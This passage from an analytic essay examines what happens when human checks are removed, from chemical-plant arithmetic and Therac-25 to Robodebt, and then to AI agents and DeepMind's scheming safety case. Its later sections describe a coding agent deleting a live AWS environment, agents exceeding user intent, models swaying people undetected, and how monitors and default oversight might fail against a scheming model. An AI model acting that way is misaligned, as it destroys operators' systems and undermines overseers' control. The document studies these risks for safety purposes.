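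The gate records in Case B provide no such ceiling. They show that one wrong order a year gets past the clerk, but not how many the clerk stops. Removing the clerk adds only 0.00025 accidents a year if *q* is 0.8, but 0.099 if *q* is 0.01. Somebody has to count the wrong orders that reach the clerk to find out which value of *q* is closer to the truth.

Another assumption in the model is that the gate technician is equally good at catching the errors the clerk used to stop and those the clerk let through. Suppose nine of the ten wrong orders look odd on the form and the clerk stops all nine, while the tenth looks normal and gets past. Suppose also that the technician still misses orders like the tenth one time in ten, but finds the other nine easier to spot and misses only one in 100 of them. Without the clerk, the accident frequency is then (1 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.01) × 0.01 = 0.0019, which is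 nearly double the frequency with the clerk rather than ten times it.

The nine could instead be especially hard to spot at the gate, for example if the technician only compares samples with delivery notes. If the technician misses half of the nine, the frequency is (1 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.5) × 0.01 = 0.046, or 46 times the original. A pass-through probability measured while the clerk is at work may therefore not apply afterwards. The technician may also become less careful if five times as many tankers are waiting.

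Some checks introduce errors. A clerk might misread a correct order and change its code to the wrong one. If the attentive clerk does this once a year, two wrong orders get past instead of one, and removing the clerk makes accidents five times as frequent, rather than ten times. The less attentive clerk stops only two wrong orders a year, so if that clerk creates three, the plant would be safer without the approval.

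Safety measures can also do harm through the work or delay they cause. The Safety Case Forum warns that an overly conservative analysis may lead to extra inspections that expose maintenance workers to radiation, or may delay the dismantling of a hazardous site. The budget approval could similarly do harm by delaying repairs. Suppose the interlock's sensor breaks once a year and replacing it is delayed three days for the clerk's signature while deliveries continue. Three days is about 0.8 per cent of the year, so the interlock's pass-through probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.018. Since the clerk stops one wrong order in five, the accident frequency is then about 0.0145 per year, compared with 0.01 if the plant had no approval step and no delay. Letting engineers buy safety parts without approval, while the clerk still checks chemical orders, would reduce the frequency to 0.008 per year.

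## What happened when automation removed such checks

The clerk's pass-through probability at the imaginary chemical plant was an assumed value. Real organisations rarely measure this probability before they remove a check, so the evidence comes from changes that were studied for another reason or investigated after people were hurt. In the five cases here, text messages replaced shared radio, software in Michigan decided who had committed benefit fraud, software in Australia calculated who had been overpaid, a radiation machine lost some of its hardware protection, and British banks stopped taking three days to transfer money.

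### Pilots who overhear other aircraft

Air traffic controllers speak to many aircraft on one radio frequency, so each crew also hears instructions and reports that concern others. Researchers call this party-line information. A crew may learn that the aircraft ahead has hit turbulence, or that the controller has just sent another aircraft across their runway. This protection is mostly incidental, because nobody set up shared frequencies to let pilots check on controllers. Over the oceans, however, pilots deliberately keep a listening watch on common frequencies.

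Around 1990, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was planning to send some instructions to individual aircraft as text, through a system known as data link. It wanted to do this because voice channels were crowded and because a quarter of the more than 14,000 incident reports that American aviation staff filed in 1985 and 1986 involved problems in passing information between air and ground. But pilots cannot overhear a text message sent to another aircraft, so researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), funded by the FAA and NASA, studied what information pilots would lose.

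Midkiff and Hansman (1992), in *Identification of Important "Party Line" Informational Elements*, describe a survey of 1,500 American Airlines crew members based in Chicago, of whom only 184 replied. They rated types of overheard information from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and all but three scored above the midpoint. Reports of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, scored highest, followed by an aircraft on the runway where the crew was about to land and an aircraft crossing the runway during take-off. Pilots rated the value of overheard talk for catching controllers' mistakes at 3.9, but its reliability for this at only 3.1. The ratings may partly reflect news of a runway collision in Los Angeles that occurred while the survey was out.

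A second survey went to 4,375 private, commuter, airline and military pilots. More than 715 had answered when Pritchett and Hansman published the first results in *Preliminary Analysis of Pilot Ratings of "Party Line" Information Importance*. Pilots again valued overheard talk most near airports. Private pilots valued it in cruise as well, perhaps because they rarely fly long distances at high altitude, away from busy controllers. In the final data, 42 per cent of all ratings were "critical", according to *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications* (Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff, 1995).

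The MIT researchers also put seven airline crews in a NASA simulator, because pilots' opinions don't establish what they do with the information. The crews flew between Los Angeles, San Francisco and Sacramento while controllers and people playing other pilots read from a script with nine events that a crew could detect by listening. Observers used recordings and flight data to judge whether each crew had noticed each event and whether it had responded. The researchers lost a few results to technical problems and a scripting error.

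| Event that crews could overhear | Did not notice | Noticed but did not act | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windshear on the approach | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Long delays for other aircraft in the holding pattern | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Turbulence ahead | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Aircraft failing to stop at a taxiway junction | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Aircraft still on the landing runway | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Crossing traffic during the climb | 1 | 6 | 0 |
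| Controller forgets to turn the crew's aircraft | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Light aircraft entering the holding area | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Aircraft crossing the runway during take-off | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The crews acted in 17 of the 20 trials that involved weather or delays, but in only 2 of the 40 that involved other traffic. When an aircraft was blocking their landing runway, all seven crews discussed it and prepared to abandon the landing, but none abandoned it until the tower told them to. No crew noticed the aircraft crossing the runway in front of them, though pilots in the first survey had ranked that information third.

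Hansman and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Crews heard about windshear and delays when they were less busy and could respond without asking a controller. In the traffic events, they would have had to assume that a controller had made a mistake, with little other evidence. The simulator also lacked the display that shows nearby aircraft in a modern cockpit. A test of seven crews from one airline in an unfamiliar cockpit cannot provide a precise pass-through probability. A crew that only looks out of the window more carefully may also still avoid a collision. But relying on the survey alone would have led to a large overestimate of how often overheard talk stops a controller's error.

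Overheard talk also causes errors. Neumeier, Mitman and colleagues (1994) searched American incident reports for *Flight Deck Party Line/Situational Awareness* and found pilots who had made dangerous decisions after mishearing others or hearing incorrect information. In almost half of the mistaken actions, pilots followed an instruction meant for an aircraft with a similar call sign. Sending the instruction as a text message to one aircraft largely removes that risk.

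Listening to other aircraft on the radio also takes effort. In *The effects of party line communication on flight task performance* (Hodgetts, Farmer and colleagues, 2005), eight Dutch pilots flew a simulator in crews of two. Each crew made six landings, three of them with other aircraft talking in the background. With the talk, the pilots reported more workload, frustration and distraction, and their touchdown points varied more, but steady flight was no worse. The touchdown result is puzzling because there was almost no background talk during the final approach. Hodgetts and colleagues could only suggest that the distraction had built up earlier.

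In a later desktop-simulator experiment, crews received text messages about nearby events as well as their own instructions. They were about as aware of their situation as crews who used the radio, with no significant difference. The result suggests that a deliberate replacement can work, though it doesn't cover a system that sends crews only their own instructions.

Aviation authorities have kept most of the party line anyway. The Data Communications Implementation Team's *NAS Data Communications Guide* (2025), which describes American practice, presents data link as a supplement to some routine voice messages and lets flight crews choose whether to participate. It covers clearances before departure and messages en route. According to *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC*, a page by the American pilots' union ALPA, controllers use voice when an instruction needs immediate action. European rules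 require most aircraft flying above about 28,500 feet to carry the equipment, but SKYbrary's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* says that voice must remain available and that data link is only for non-urgent messages. *CPDLC General Safety Considerations* lists the loss of overheard talk as a safety issue and suggests using voice when several aircraft may be in conflict.

This is close to what the MIT researchers advised. They urged particular caution near airports and considered tower and approach frequencies poor places to start using data link. But their work may not be the reason. A reply by data link can take minutes instead of seconds, which would rule it out for urgent instructions near a runway even if overhearing other radio calls were of no use.

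### Fraud findings in Michigan

An unemployment agency that suspects fraud has to find out whether a claimant lied, made a mistake or did nothing wrong. In Michigan, software called MiDAS took over many of these decisions on 1 October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports and sent a questionnaire when the two differed. According to Justia's summary of an appeal ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the software treated certain multiple-choice answers as fraud, as well as any failure to reply.

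The official who used to make the decision was a designed barrier against wrong findings. An official who opens a file may also notice things that no procedure mentions, such as a questionnaire sent to an old address. Officials work slowly, which limits how many people an agency can wrongly accuse in a week.

Steve Gray, a lawyer who represented claimants, noticed a sharp rise in fraud cases at about the time the software came into use. In July he told Michigan Public (2015) that it was producing findings "without any human intervention". In August the agency stopped letting the software decide alone.

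The error rates given earlier, 93 per cent for the computer alone and 44 per cent with staff involved, are interim results from the agency's later review of its findings. The first comes from more than 20,000 cases that the agency reviewed in 2016. The second comes from another 28,000, of which it had reviewed about half by May 2017 (Associated Press, 2017). By August the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 unappealed cases and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 per cent (WKAR, 2017). It was refunding more than $20.8 million.

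Robert Charette gave a fuller breakdown in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018. The computer alone decided 40,195 cases, of which 85 per cent were wrong, and people took some part in another 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong. These numbers add up to the agency's totals, so 85 per cent is a better figure for the automated cases than 93.

We can't work out how many false accusations the staff stopped from the gap between 85 and 44 per cent, because the review covered only findings of fraud and not the cases staff had looked at and dropped. Suppose staff received 1,000 suspected frauds, of which 850 were false, and confirmed all 150 real ones. For 44 per cent of their findings to be false, they must have let through about 118 of the 850. Their pass-through probability would be 0.14, which is far lower than one would guess from the two percentages. But staff could also have reached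 44 per cent without dropping any cases, if only 44 per cent of the suspected frauds they received had been false.

The two groups probably differed. The agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, and a claimant who sent back a detailed answer may have been more likely to get a person's attention than one who never replied. The software also worked through cases going back to 2007. These old cases were more complicated, partly because of records converted from an earlier system, according to a 2014 consultants' report cited by Government Technology. If the computer handled most of them alone, its error rate would have been higher for that reason too. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes the second group as having "some level of staff involvement", which could mean anything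 from a proper investigation to a single mouse click.

The harm had other causes besides the missing officials. The software's rules treated people who did not reply as guilty, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the forms it generated did not adequately tell people that they were accused of fraud. Better letters might have prevented many false findings even with no official involved. Staff involvement was at best an unreliable protection for the people the agency accused, since 44 per cent of findings were wrong even when staff took part.

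During the pandemic, the same agency removed checks that worked in the opposite direction. It took fraud controls out of MiDAS to pay a flood of claims faster, according to an audit described by Bridge Michigan. The auditors asked for better "human intervention".

### What Australian officers did before Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also used software to find people whose benefits did not match their income. A Royal Commission described the earlier process in its July 2023 report. When tax records disagreed with what a person had told the benefits office, an officer looked into the case and contacted the person, and could ask employers for payslips. Officers sometimes estimated income by averaging, but this was not the usual way of proving a debt.

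Payslips mattered because Australia calculates these benefits by the fortnight, whereas the tax office's figures covered longer periods. Suppose somebody is out of work for 13 fortnights and claims benefits, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the next 13 and claims nothing. The tax office records $26,000 for the year. Averaged over the year, this is $1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. An officer with the payslips would see at once that the person earned all the money after the claims ended.

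Under Robodebt, the person had to find the payslips, sometimes from years earlier. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the annual figure without realising how it would be used, the system averaged it. The government eventually accepted that it could not lawfully base debts on averaging alone. A federal judge approving a settlement in 2021 said the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and collected about A$751 million of it.

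In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the department responsible for benefits policy advised that averaging did not fit the law. Compliance officers who knew how the old investigations worked also raised concerns once the scheme was running. Managers and ministers went ahead with the scheme, which was expected to save a large amount of money.

Officers had protected people by searching for payslips, so their presence alone would not have been enough. In the scheme's first year, staff still handled reviews by hand, but they applied averaging when people did not respond. An official who no longer searches for payslips offers little more protection than the software. Robodebt therefore provides better evidence than Michigan about which part of the human work mattered, because for Michigan we know only that a person took some part.

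### The Therac-25 and its missing hardware

The Therac-25 was a Canadian machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. If that beam fired without the target in place, it could kill the patient. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, 1993) reconstructs what went wrong.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe. These were designed barriers that did not rely on a person. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, replaced many of them with software in the Therac-25, including some it had developed for the older machines.

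Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. In two of the accidents, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator had typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The two patients received roughly a hundred times the intended dose, and both died.

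After the accidents in Tyler, Texas, a physicist at the University of Chicago found that his centre's Therac-20 had the same software error. Its fuses tended to blow when a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week, and stopped blowing as the students learned the usual way to type. The students' unusual sequences of commands were triggering the error, and the hardware was shutting the machine down before it could hurt anyone.

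The interlocks had therefore been protecting patients from software errors, although the people using the machine saw only a blown fuse. Nobody had recorded this protection as a function of the hardware. The older machines' good record gave the manufacturer confidence in the software, but the fuses were partly responsible for that record. This mistake resembles the one at the chemical plant's gate, where the records already include the effect of the clerk's work.

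The safety analysis could not have revealed the problem because the manufacturer left out software errors, on the grounds that testing had dealt with them. The analysis, done in 1983, used a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could combine to cause an accident. The manufacturer put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, but Leveson and Turner could find no justification for the number.

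The link between removal and harm is unusually clear in the two Tyler accidents, because the same fault blew a fuse on the machine with hardware interlocks and killed patients on the one without them. The link is less clear in the other accidents, because a different software error caused the last overdose and investigators never established the cause of some of the earlier ones. Leveson and Turner also blame poor handling of the first reports and cryptic error messages that operators had learned to ignore. Hardware interlocks would probably have stopped most of these overdoses whatever started them, but that is a judgement about the design, without the direct comparison available for Tyler.

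### British payments that took three days

Until 2008, online and telephone payments in Britain usually took three working days to arrive. The delay arose because banks processed payments in batches, and it was not meant to prevent fraud. Regulators regarded it as a nuisance for customers and pressed the banks to end it. But it was also an incidental barrier to fraud, because a customer who noticed a strange payment on the first day had a chance of stopping it before a thief could withdraw the money.

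In May 2008 the banks launched Faster Payments, which usually moves money within seconds or a couple of hours. By the industry's count, losses from online banking fraud rose from £22.6 million in 2007 to £52.5 million in 2008 and £59.7 million in 2009.

Other things changed at the same time as the payment system. Phishing attacks, in which criminals send fake messages to steal passwords, rose from about 26,000 in 2007 to about 44,000 in 2008, by the industry's count. More customers were also banking online. Losses then fell to £46.7 million in 2010 and £35.4 million in 2011, although payments stayed fast and their number grew. The banks had given many customers card readers that generate a new code for each payment, and had improved their monitoring. Speed may well have helped thieves, but these figures are not enough to separate its effect from those of the other changes.

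Later figures concern a different crime, authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the victim to send the money, for example by posing as a builder or the police. The industry body UK Finance put losses at £354 million in 2018, £583 million in 2021 and £451 million in 2024. Losses were about £257 million in the first half of 2025, 12 per cent more than a year earlier.

These numbers are even harder to connect to the 2008 change. UK Finance began collecting them only in 2017, so no comparable figure exists for the time of slow payments. Criminals found new victims through social media, and many people moved their shopping and banking online during the pandemic. A voluntary code that began in 2019 made refunds more likely, which gave victims a reason to report losses they might not have reported before. The number of Faster Payments also grew from about 2 billion in 2018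 to about 5 billion in 2024, so the loss per payment roughly halved.

A delay would not stop every fraud of this kind. Someone who thinks they are buying a car may discover the truth after a day, but the victim of an investment scam may believe in it for months, so a three-day delay would make almost no difference to them.

Some people saw the risk of fast payments in advance. In 2007, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued that tracing and recovering stolen money was central to fighting phishing, and that irreversible payments help thieves. In 2016, the consumer group Which? formally complained to regulators about how little protection victims of push payment fraud had.

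The government restored some of the delay in October 2024. Banks must normally complete a payment by the end of the next business day, but they may now take up to four business days after receiving the order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody is defrauding the customer and need time to contact the customer or others, such as the police. The delay was once an incidental barrier against fraud and is now a designed one. It affects far fewer honest customers than the old three-day delay, which applied to everybody, but it only works if the bank suspects fraud.

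It is too early to judge the effect. Losses rose in the first half of 2025, but this does not prove that the delays failed, just as the rise in 2008 did not prove that speed caused the fraud. In the same month that the delays were introduced, regulators made most banks refund victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost, so any later fall in losses could come from either change.

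### Who noticed, and whether removal caused the harm

| Change | Who saw the risk beforehand | What took over | Evidence that removal caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data link for pilots | Pilots and researchers | Text messages, with voice kept for urgent instructions | None from accidents; simulators show both losses and gains |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Nobody, as far as the public record shows | Matching rules and questionnaires | Moderate, but the groups may differ |
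| Robodebt | Government lawyers | Averaging, unless people supplied payslips | Strong for the lost search for payslips |
| Therac-25 | Nobody, as far as the public record shows | Software checks | Strong for the Tyler accidents, weaker for the others |
| Faster Payments | At least one security researcher | Banks' own fraud checks | Weak, because much else changed |

Pilots knew about the party line because they used it every day. They also had unions, and the FAA needed them to accept the new equipment, so researchers had a reason to ask them about it. In Michigan, claimants whose files an official quietly corrected never learned that anything had gone wrong, and even if they had known, they had no part in choosing the software. At the Therac-20 hospitals, a fuse blew every time the protection worked, but the students thought the blown fuses meant that the machine was unreliable.

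Knowing about a protection doesn't guarantee that anyone keeps it. Robodebt's lawyers identified the legal problem before the scheme started, but people who expected to save money overruled them. Benefit recipients bore the cost of the error. With fast payments, customers also bore much of the cost, at least until banks had to refund them. Pilots, by contrast, would be aboard the aircraft if losing overheard talk caused a collision.

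The cases also differ in how much was removed at once. Data link was introduced over decades, alongside the radio, and a crew that prefers voice can still ask for an instruction that way. MiDAS and Robodebt replaced the usual procedure for tens or hundreds of thousands of people before anyone had checked a sample of results against the old method. A sample of a few hundred files would have been enough. If 85 per cent of Michigan's automated findings are wrong, an official who rechecks only 20 of them should expect to reverse 17.

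## Unlisted human checks in the use of AI agents and in AI safety cases

In Michigan and Australia, software took over particular steps of a fixed procedure. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that can run commands, change files and operate other software. It can take over almost any task that a person does at a computer, often with that person's permissions. Most organisations wrote their approval rules for people, so a second approval may no longer apply when an agent does the work. The person who used to notice mistakes during the work may also no longer see them.

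### The missing approval at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a system that customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, use to see their spending went down for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and that Kiro deleted the software environment to rebuild it. Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. In this incident and another, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required.

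In its public reply, Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. Afterwards, it made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

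In both accounts, an engineer's permissions were too broad, and Amazon tightened peer review afterwards. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but a person might have made it less often, because an engineer about to delete a live environment by hand might hesitate or ask a colleague. That hesitation would be an incidental barrier, and it could keep excessive permissions from causing harm for years. No published account establishes that such hesitation had been protecting Amazon, and the company says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.

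Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour outage during which customers could not check out. Internal documents described a trend of incidents tied to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that it was caused by an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not by faulty AI-written code. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior vice president planned further safeguards, including a rule that a more senior engineer must approve AI-assisted changes.

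Peer review and senior sign-off are both designed barriers, because engineers use them to stop faulty changes. The December outage was therefore mainly a case where a designed barrier did not apply. The new sign-off may help, but that will depend on whether the senior engineers have time to read the changes. In DORA's surveys of software teams, approval by people outside the team did not reduce failures.

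### Approving an agent's commands

A coding agent can also ask its user for permission before each risky step, as Anthropic's Claude Code did by default until August 2026. These prompts are a designed barrier against destructive commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published some months later, reports 97 per cent.

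A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 99 commands in 100 are safe, a perfectly attentive user approves 99 per cent of them. To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The company also gave the same commands to auto mode, an AI check that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. The published totals give this breakdown:

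| | AI check blocked | AI check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' pass-through probability was 0.86 and the AI check's was 0.11. The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Keeping both checks would have added little. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI check allowed, the testers blocked six, or 5 per cent, although they blocked 14 per cent overall. The two checks therefore seem to have missed some of the same commands. Multiplying their separate pass-through probabilities gives an estimate of about 100 commands getting past both, but the actual number was 110.

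This is the best evidence so far that an AI check can catch more than the people it replaces. Under the break-even condition for replacing a check, dangerous commands would have to reach the AI check nearly eight times as often before it let through more of them than the testers did. In Anthropic's data, teams using auto mode completed about 25 per cent more code changes, far too small an increase to cancel the benefit.

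The testers, however, were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. These figures are consistent with the test results, but users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic also sells the product, although it published enough detail for readers to check some of its reasoning.

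The AI check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported testing it on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Employees had stopped some of the 52 actions themselves, so people working on their own projects do sometimes catch such errors. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in its August post it still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

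An AI check also needs to be independent of the agent. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. But the check, like the agent, is a Claude model, and two models from the same developer may share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI with human intentions and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses. They did not study monitoring, so their result is only a reason to test for shared weaknesses there too.

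### Reading the plan

Users treat some approvals differently. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic. Presumably they read the plan mainly to see whether it will produce the software they want. If so, they may also notice that it involves deleting a database, which makes the approval partly an incidental barrier against harm. The strength of this barrier is unknown, because the 39 per cent may include plans that users rejected for reasons unrelated to danger, such as ugliness.

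The prompts may also have helped users keep track of the agent's work, since each one paused the agent and showed the user what it was about to do. Users who stopped reading the prompts lost most of that information, but perhaps not all of it. Anthropic's study measured only whether testers blocked the planted command, so it doesn't show whether people who see no prompts are slower to notice that a long task has gone wrong.

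The checks on a destructive command by a coding agent can be sorted as follows. The last three rows describe common working practices, not findings from the incidents:

| Check | Main reason for it | Barrier against the destructive command |
|---|---|---|
| Second engineer's approval | To stop faulty changes | Designed |
| Permission prompt | To let the user stop unwanted actions | Designed |
| AI check on each action | To block harmful actions | Designed |
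| Approval of the agent's plan | To agree on the work | Probably both |
| Engineer typing each command | No other way to do the job | Incidental |
| Manager's approval of cloud spending | To control costs | Incidental |

The published incidents concern the designed checks in this table, but the incidental ones may still be important. A company that investigates an outage looks for the rule that failed, and no rule required an engineer to hesitate, so hesitation would appear in the record only if somebody compared the same task done by hand and by an agent.

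### DeepMind's argument from default oversight

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's leading model, almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming when staff used it inside the company.

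To do so, they argued, a model would need basic situational awareness, meaning that it can find out and use facts about its own circumstances. It would also need stealth, the ability to act without being caught, at the level of the most skilled people. The requirement for stealth rests on a comparison with employees:

1. Ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company.
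2. The company will oversee AI agents at least as closely as it oversees people.
3. AI agents resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.
4. So a model would need the stealth of the most skilled people to cause severe harm.

Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on five tasks requiring stealth and eleven requiring situational awareness, and concluded that it lacked the necessary abilities.

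Six outside reviewers examined this safety case for about a day a week over three months. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praise it for setting out its structure and some of its own weaknesses more openly than most. But they found little support for the first three steps. A diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found neither in DeepMind's paper, only a short paragraph about how well oversight of employees had worked in the past, which they call an intuitive analogy.

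They also could not find out what default oversight consists of. The safety case does not specify who reviews an agent's work, who can stop the agent or how quickly. It does not make clear whether "internal deployment" means deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees.

### What "default oversight" contains

The phrase covers whatever an employer happens to do that keeps employees from causing great harm. At most large companies, this probably includes designed barriers, such as access controls, security logs and reviews of important code, as well as many incidental ones. A researcher who wants more computing time must justify the cost to a manager. A programmer who changes another team's software must explain the change to people who care mainly about whether it works. Colleagues who share an office ask what somebody is working on and notice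 when the answer makes no sense. People also type slowly and go home at night, which limits how much damage one person can do before somebody notices.

Google DeepMind has not published such a list, so these are only plausible examples. But the past record that supports the first step of its argument would reflect every barrier that was working at the time, whatever its purpose. The analyst at the chemical plant has the same problem, because the old gate records already include the clerk's effect.

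Suppose unlisted barriers stopped nine in ten of the harmful changes that got past the listed controls. Agents that face only the listed controls would then get ten times as many through. If the agents also made ten times as many harmful changes, perhaps because they do far more work, the company would suffer a hundred times as much harm with all its listed controls still in place.

Some incidental barriers would still apply to an agent, because its computing time costs money and its code has to work. Some designed barriers may work better, since a company can record everything an agent does but not everything an employee thinks or says. The second step of the argument could therefore be true at a company that took care to make it true, but someone would have to compare the two sets of barriers to find out.

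Phuong and colleagues raised much of this themselves. They listed the possible objections that an agent may act faster than people can follow, have more opportunities to cause harm, or produce more code than people can properly review. They also noted that a company may oversee agents less closely to save money. They still expected their conclusion to hold for the near future, and limited it to models released within about four months. Barrett and colleagues object that Phuong and colleagues neither estimated these risks nor explained why the risks were acceptable.

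### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Barrett and colleagues offer two accidents as counter-examples to the claim about human employees. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In both cases, ordinary controls let through a single bad change, so no one needed stealth to cause the damage.

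The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which penalised Knight in 2013, found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Knight lacked a designed barrier against this mistake because it had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. These might have served as an incidental barrier instead, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

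Both cases were accidents, but the safety case's main claim appears to cover accidents as well as scheming. The claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood this wording to be deliberately broad, because oversight was expected to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

If the claim is only about scheming, the accidents are weaker evidence. They show that ordinary controls can let through a disastrous change, but not how often. A schemer who kept trying might well need considerable stealth to avoid getting caught. Knight's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, so only CrowdStrike clearly meets their definition. They briefly mention a third case that fits scheming better, in which the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in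 2008 after a trader deliberately concealed unauthorised deals. Phuong and colleagues could answer, though, that the trader was unusually good at concealment.

The first step therefore looks false as a general rule, but a weaker claim may be true, such as that employees rarely cause severe harm on purpose. If so, part of the reason may be that few employees want to, and that reason does not apply when the argument assumes that the AI system does want to.

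### Losing the people who understand the work

Oversight can also weaken when the AI system is trying to help. Barrett and colleagues describe how this might happen at a company like Google. Teams first use AI for low-risk work such as documentation and testing. It does this well, so they give it harder tasks and check less of its work. Eventually it writes most new software, and the engineers no longer understand their own systems well enough to recognise a fault. The reviewers call this a functional loss of control and consider it highly plausible unless companies act to prevent it.

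Engineers' understanding of a system is an incidental barrier. They gain it by building the system, which their employer has them do to get the software. At Esso's Longford plant, operators similarly picked up technical knowledge from engineers who were there for other reasons. A company could replace this barrier with a designed one, for instance by paying engineers to study code that an agent wrote, but it would give up some of the savings from using the agent.

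The reviewers' account is a forecast based on other industries, not on measurements at Google. It also assumes that people understood the old systems well, which they may not have. AI can also explain code, so understanding need not fall. But the same reviewers note that in DeepMind's tests, AI models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time. Engineers who learn about a system only from the AI that built it would have little protection against a wrong explanation.

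### What DeepMind changed in 2026

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a deployment or had published it only as research, so they judged it by the stricter standard. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) repeated the argument about stealth and situational awareness for the next major model, which solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. The company added that research in this area was at an early stage and that it had not set explicit risk acceptance criteria for these tests.

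The threshold changed the following April. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks, defines a new level for models that can get around "basic oversight mechanisms" and know enough about their circumstances that the company cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. This level requires much less than the stealth of the most skilled people. Once a model reaches it, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses such as building security systems or automating AI research. If that risk is unacceptable, the company will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

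The new rules came out ten days before the review, so the published review cannot have prompted them, although DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft.

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026), published in June, announced a plan to treat DeepMind's own agents as possible insider threats. Phuong and colleagues (2025) had also compared agents with employees, but they relied on oversight that had been good enough for employees. Under the new plan, DeepMind assumes that an agent may behave like a malicious employee and builds defences for that case. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on safety and alignment, told Fortune (2026) that it had borrowed a lot from how security teams deal with malicious employees.

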